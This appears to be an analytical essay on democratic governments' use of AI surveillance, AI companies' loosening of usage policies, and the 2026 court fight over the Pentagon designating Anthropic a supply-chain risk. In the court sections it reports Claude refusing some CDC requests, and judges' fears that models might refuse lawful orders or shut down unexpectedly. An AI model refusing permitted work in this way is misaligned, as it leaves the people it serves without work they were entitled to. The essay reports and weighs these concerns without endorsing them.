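Moscow's system most resembles the police file on protest organisers. The city introduced it as a convenient way for passengers to pay, and police then used it to find protesters. Past protesters reported that officers arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest.

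Flock Safety shows how surveillance can spread without a central plan. The company's cameras operate in over 6,000 American cities. Police, homeowners' associations and shops all buy them, and the private customers own what their cameras record. Informal sharing arrangements let federal agencies get around state laws on licence-plate data. Sania and colleagues cite a report that a Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion.

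Suppose the police with the protest file want to know who attended a planning meeting. A homeowners' association owns the nearest camera, Flock runs the network, and an officer in another county searches it, giving "investigation" as the reason. If an organiser complains, each can say that somebody else is responsible. Sania and colleagues conclude that fragmented systems can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible for them. They add that Flock cannot detect abuse by its users.

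The study probably makes democracies look worse than they are, because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that restrain them for later research. Such restraints mattered in Amsterdam, where outside evaluators examined the welfare system, the city disclosed the results of a pilot, and officials abandoned the system after it did worse than the process it was meant to improve on. The researchers also recorded which features a system had but did not measure how much harm each one did. Their results therefore show that democracies use some of the same tools as autocracies, but not that people in Amsterdam and Xinjiang face similar dangers.

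The researchers also found little public information about how developers had designed and tested most of the systems, and they relied on sources in English. Investigators had uncovered more about the technical workings of China's platform than about Flock's. A system may therefore have features that the comparison omits because no journalist or auditor has found them.

None of the six systems depends on a highly capable model. In Xinjiang, authorities reportedly used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Even if frontier safety frameworks had included surveillance, they would therefore not have covered these systems.

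### How companies changed their rules for governments

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a company's AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all relaxed their rules on government work between 2023 and 2026.

| Company | Position in 2023 | First major change | Position by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military or warfare use | January 2024: dropped that ban but still forbade developing weapons | Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, with some stated limits |
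| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: removed both promises | Held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Anthropic | One general policy for customers | June 2024: let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence | Also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept two bans |

The companies gave reasons for these changes. OpenAI said that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the US military's research agency, fitted its mission. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Anthropic said its exceptions would help agencies uncover human trafficking and warn of possible military action.

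Money is also a plausible reason, since all three companies won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025. The companies changed their rules before those agreements, as we would expect if they were preparing to compete for such work, but a sincere change of mind would also fit that timing. In either case, someone who writes an exception for a government has thought about what governments do with AI, so these changes are evidence of deliberate choice and hard to explain as an inherited blind spot.

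Anthropic's remaining bans covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through the technology nor see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

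The surveillance ban was also narrow. It protected Americans, but the same terms allowed foreign intelligence work. A file on a few hundred protest organisers might not count as "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon did not bind city police.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

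Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. A better model could overcome that objection, but it would strengthen the company's objection to surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

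On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. That month, Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against "AI abuses within democracies".

The two men met on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

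Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told companies that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. But on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

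Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. On 9 March it sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin, in California, suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation |
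| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation before her, the boycott and the government-wide ban were unlawful |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

After the September decision, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's business elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal her ruling.

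The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who may limit a lawful use

The government mainly argued that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, likewise said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

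This argument is stronger than the insults that came with it. Citizens did not elect Amodei and cannot vote him out if they dislike his limits. People who welcome a ban on surveillance might object to other private limits, such as an AI company forbidding regulators to use its models to investigate AI companies. If several suppliers wrote different rules, an officer might also have to remember which lawful tasks each tool could be used for.

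Michael described a more immediate problem, the risk of delay during an attack. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, agreed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

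Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view the company had no veto, because it was only declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy another company's product. Lin also treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers as undisputed, but she rejected the punishment that followed when Anthropic would not agree.

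The two sides also differed in how much they trusted "lawful" as a limit. A rule that permits every lawful use leaves legislators and judges to set the limits, as democracies normally do. This works less well when a new technology makes an old law inadequate. In our example, the police file breaks no law, so a contract for all lawful uses would allow it. In practice, government lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a secret programme is legal.

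The Electronic Frontier Foundation joined a brief supporting Anthropic but argued separately that people's privacy should not depend on company policy. Google's recent history supports this argument, since it dropped its promise on surveillance without anyone outside the company having a say. Anthropic could do the same with its ban. A statute would avoid this problem and answer the government's complaint about unelected executives. But legislators would have to pass it, and an administration that wants fewer limits may oppose it. Until a statute passes, a contract may be the only restriction available.

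### Two courts and two statutes

The courts reached opposite results partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law in the California case defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The law in the Washington case referred to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which more easily covers an uncooperative American company.

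In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. He reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what the Pentagon needed.

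Lin had examined two similar incidents and found them much less alarming. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version made for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

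The judges also disagreed about whether the timeline showed that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. According to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had always spoken publicly about AI safety, and that officials acted only when the company refused a term they considered essential. He concluded that the refusal, not the speech, had caused the designation.

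Lin answered much the same argument by pointing out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in its contracts for two years and had troubled no one. Nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public. In his own memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. The government also told her court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She inferred that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

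Her evidence strongly suggests that speech played a part. Katsas's account also fits the timing, since the demand, the deadline and the refusal all concerned a contract term. Officials may have become suspicious of the supplier because of its refusal and also wanted to punish it for its public criticism.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found no emergency that justified designating Anthropic before giving it a chance to respond. Katsas thought that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, the judges had stressed that the country was in an active military conflict. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed this against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

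Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September. She concluded that the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide whether the government had violated free speech. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although the legislative record shows that Congress had different threats in mind.

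### How a safeguard became a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the law in the California case because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide counterfeit parts or malicious code in military systems. In instructions issued in 2012, the Pentagon described the attackers as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In this conventional cybersecurity threat model, the adversary is the supplier or someone who has corrupted it, the potential victims include soldiers, and the trusted party is the Pentagon.

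Anthropic's contract reflected almost the opposite threat model. The potential adversary was a government user, the potential victims included Americans under surveillance, and the contract was the protection. In his memo, Michael applied the older model to the contract, treating the supplier as the threat. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictions, which were meant to prevent misuse, would give the company "an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

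Lin thought this stretched the law far beyond its meaning, because a saboteur works in secret and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In March she had called it an "Orwellian notion" that a company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If she was right about the government's motives, the Pentagon chose an old threat model for the useful legal powers that came with it, rather than acting on an inherited belief about suppliers.

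The judges in the Washington majority had a more technical concern. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". AI safety researchers share this worry about models that act against their users' intentions. In the final opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

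The fear that Anthropic would interfere from outside had little basis. The government did not contest that Anthropic had no way to access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic could only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. But a model that has learned to refuse certain requests can do so without any signal from Anthropic. Testing should reveal common refusals but might miss one that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

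This concern applies to other companies too, which is a problem for the Pentagon. Lin recorded that the government conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommended models that refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and the decision creates a problem for that safeguard. Katsas described the values in Claude's training, including respect for "individual privacy and political freedom", as part of how Anthropic restricts the model. A coup is illegal, so the Pentagon could accept a refusal to help with one and still insist on every lawful use. But a model might refuse a lawful order because it mistook it for an unlawful one, which is the kind of failure the majority feared. Developers would have to show that a model can tell lawful orders from unlawful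 ones under pressure, which neither side had to prove in court.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what could count as a supply-chain risk and left other contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case and has an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over its members.

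### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it announced additional wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline.

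In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He was not a neutral source, since he was criticising a competitor on the day his own company lost its position. OpenAI's approach may have one advantage, because a company that controls a working safety system doesn't have to rely only on a customer's promise. But that control might also give the Pentagon more reason to fear an interruption than Anthropic's contract did. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's terms, which suggests that technical control by a supplier was not its only objection to Anthropic.

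Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so the industry did not divide neatly into one company that resisted and others that gave in. The opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, from groups including former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union. Only Thayer filed one for the government. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right, but it shows that the fear of government misuse extended beyond one company and one political camp.

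### What changed in research, and what did not

By 2025, before the dispute, money and people from AI safety were already supporting research on surveillance by democracies. Sania and colleagues had gathered most of their evidence six months before the dispute. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity from the existential-risk community, funded the Oxford programme that supported them. The researchers cited the report on AI-enabled coups and thanked Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote it, for her feedback.

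The companies also did not add surveillance to their main safety documents after the dispute. OpenAI left it out of the framework it published three months after the designation, and Anthropic's policy still sets no limit on it, although the company had risked billions of dollars over the issue. Anthropic evidently regarded surveillance as a matter for contracts, which suggests that it chose to put the rule there rather than in its policy.

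Anthropic also continued to treat the government as a partner in security. In April 2026 it discussed its Mythos model with White House officials, and news reports said that the NSA had begun using the model. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. A company can reasonably trust an agency to defend networks while refusing to help it watch citizens, but the NSA does both.

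The dispute could lead individual researchers to write more about state misuse of AI, or less. It gave them a documented case in which a democratic government demanded fewer limits on AI and punished a company that refused. But 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment could discourage professional debate about AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". If they are right, researchers whose employers sell to the government may now write less about state misuse, while those at universities write more. Someone could test this by comparing what the two groups published before and after February 2026, though many papers begun since then will not have appeared yet.

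The court record also points to the research problem of checking whether a government keeps its promise when its requests are secret, which a capability test cannot solve. The version of Claude for national security customers already gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see these scores, and the system that records them cannot block anything. An independent inspector with a security clearance could review the scores without giving the company any say over operations. But someone would first have to decide which kinds of surveillance the scores should flag, and whether the inspector could act on a use that was harmful but lawful.
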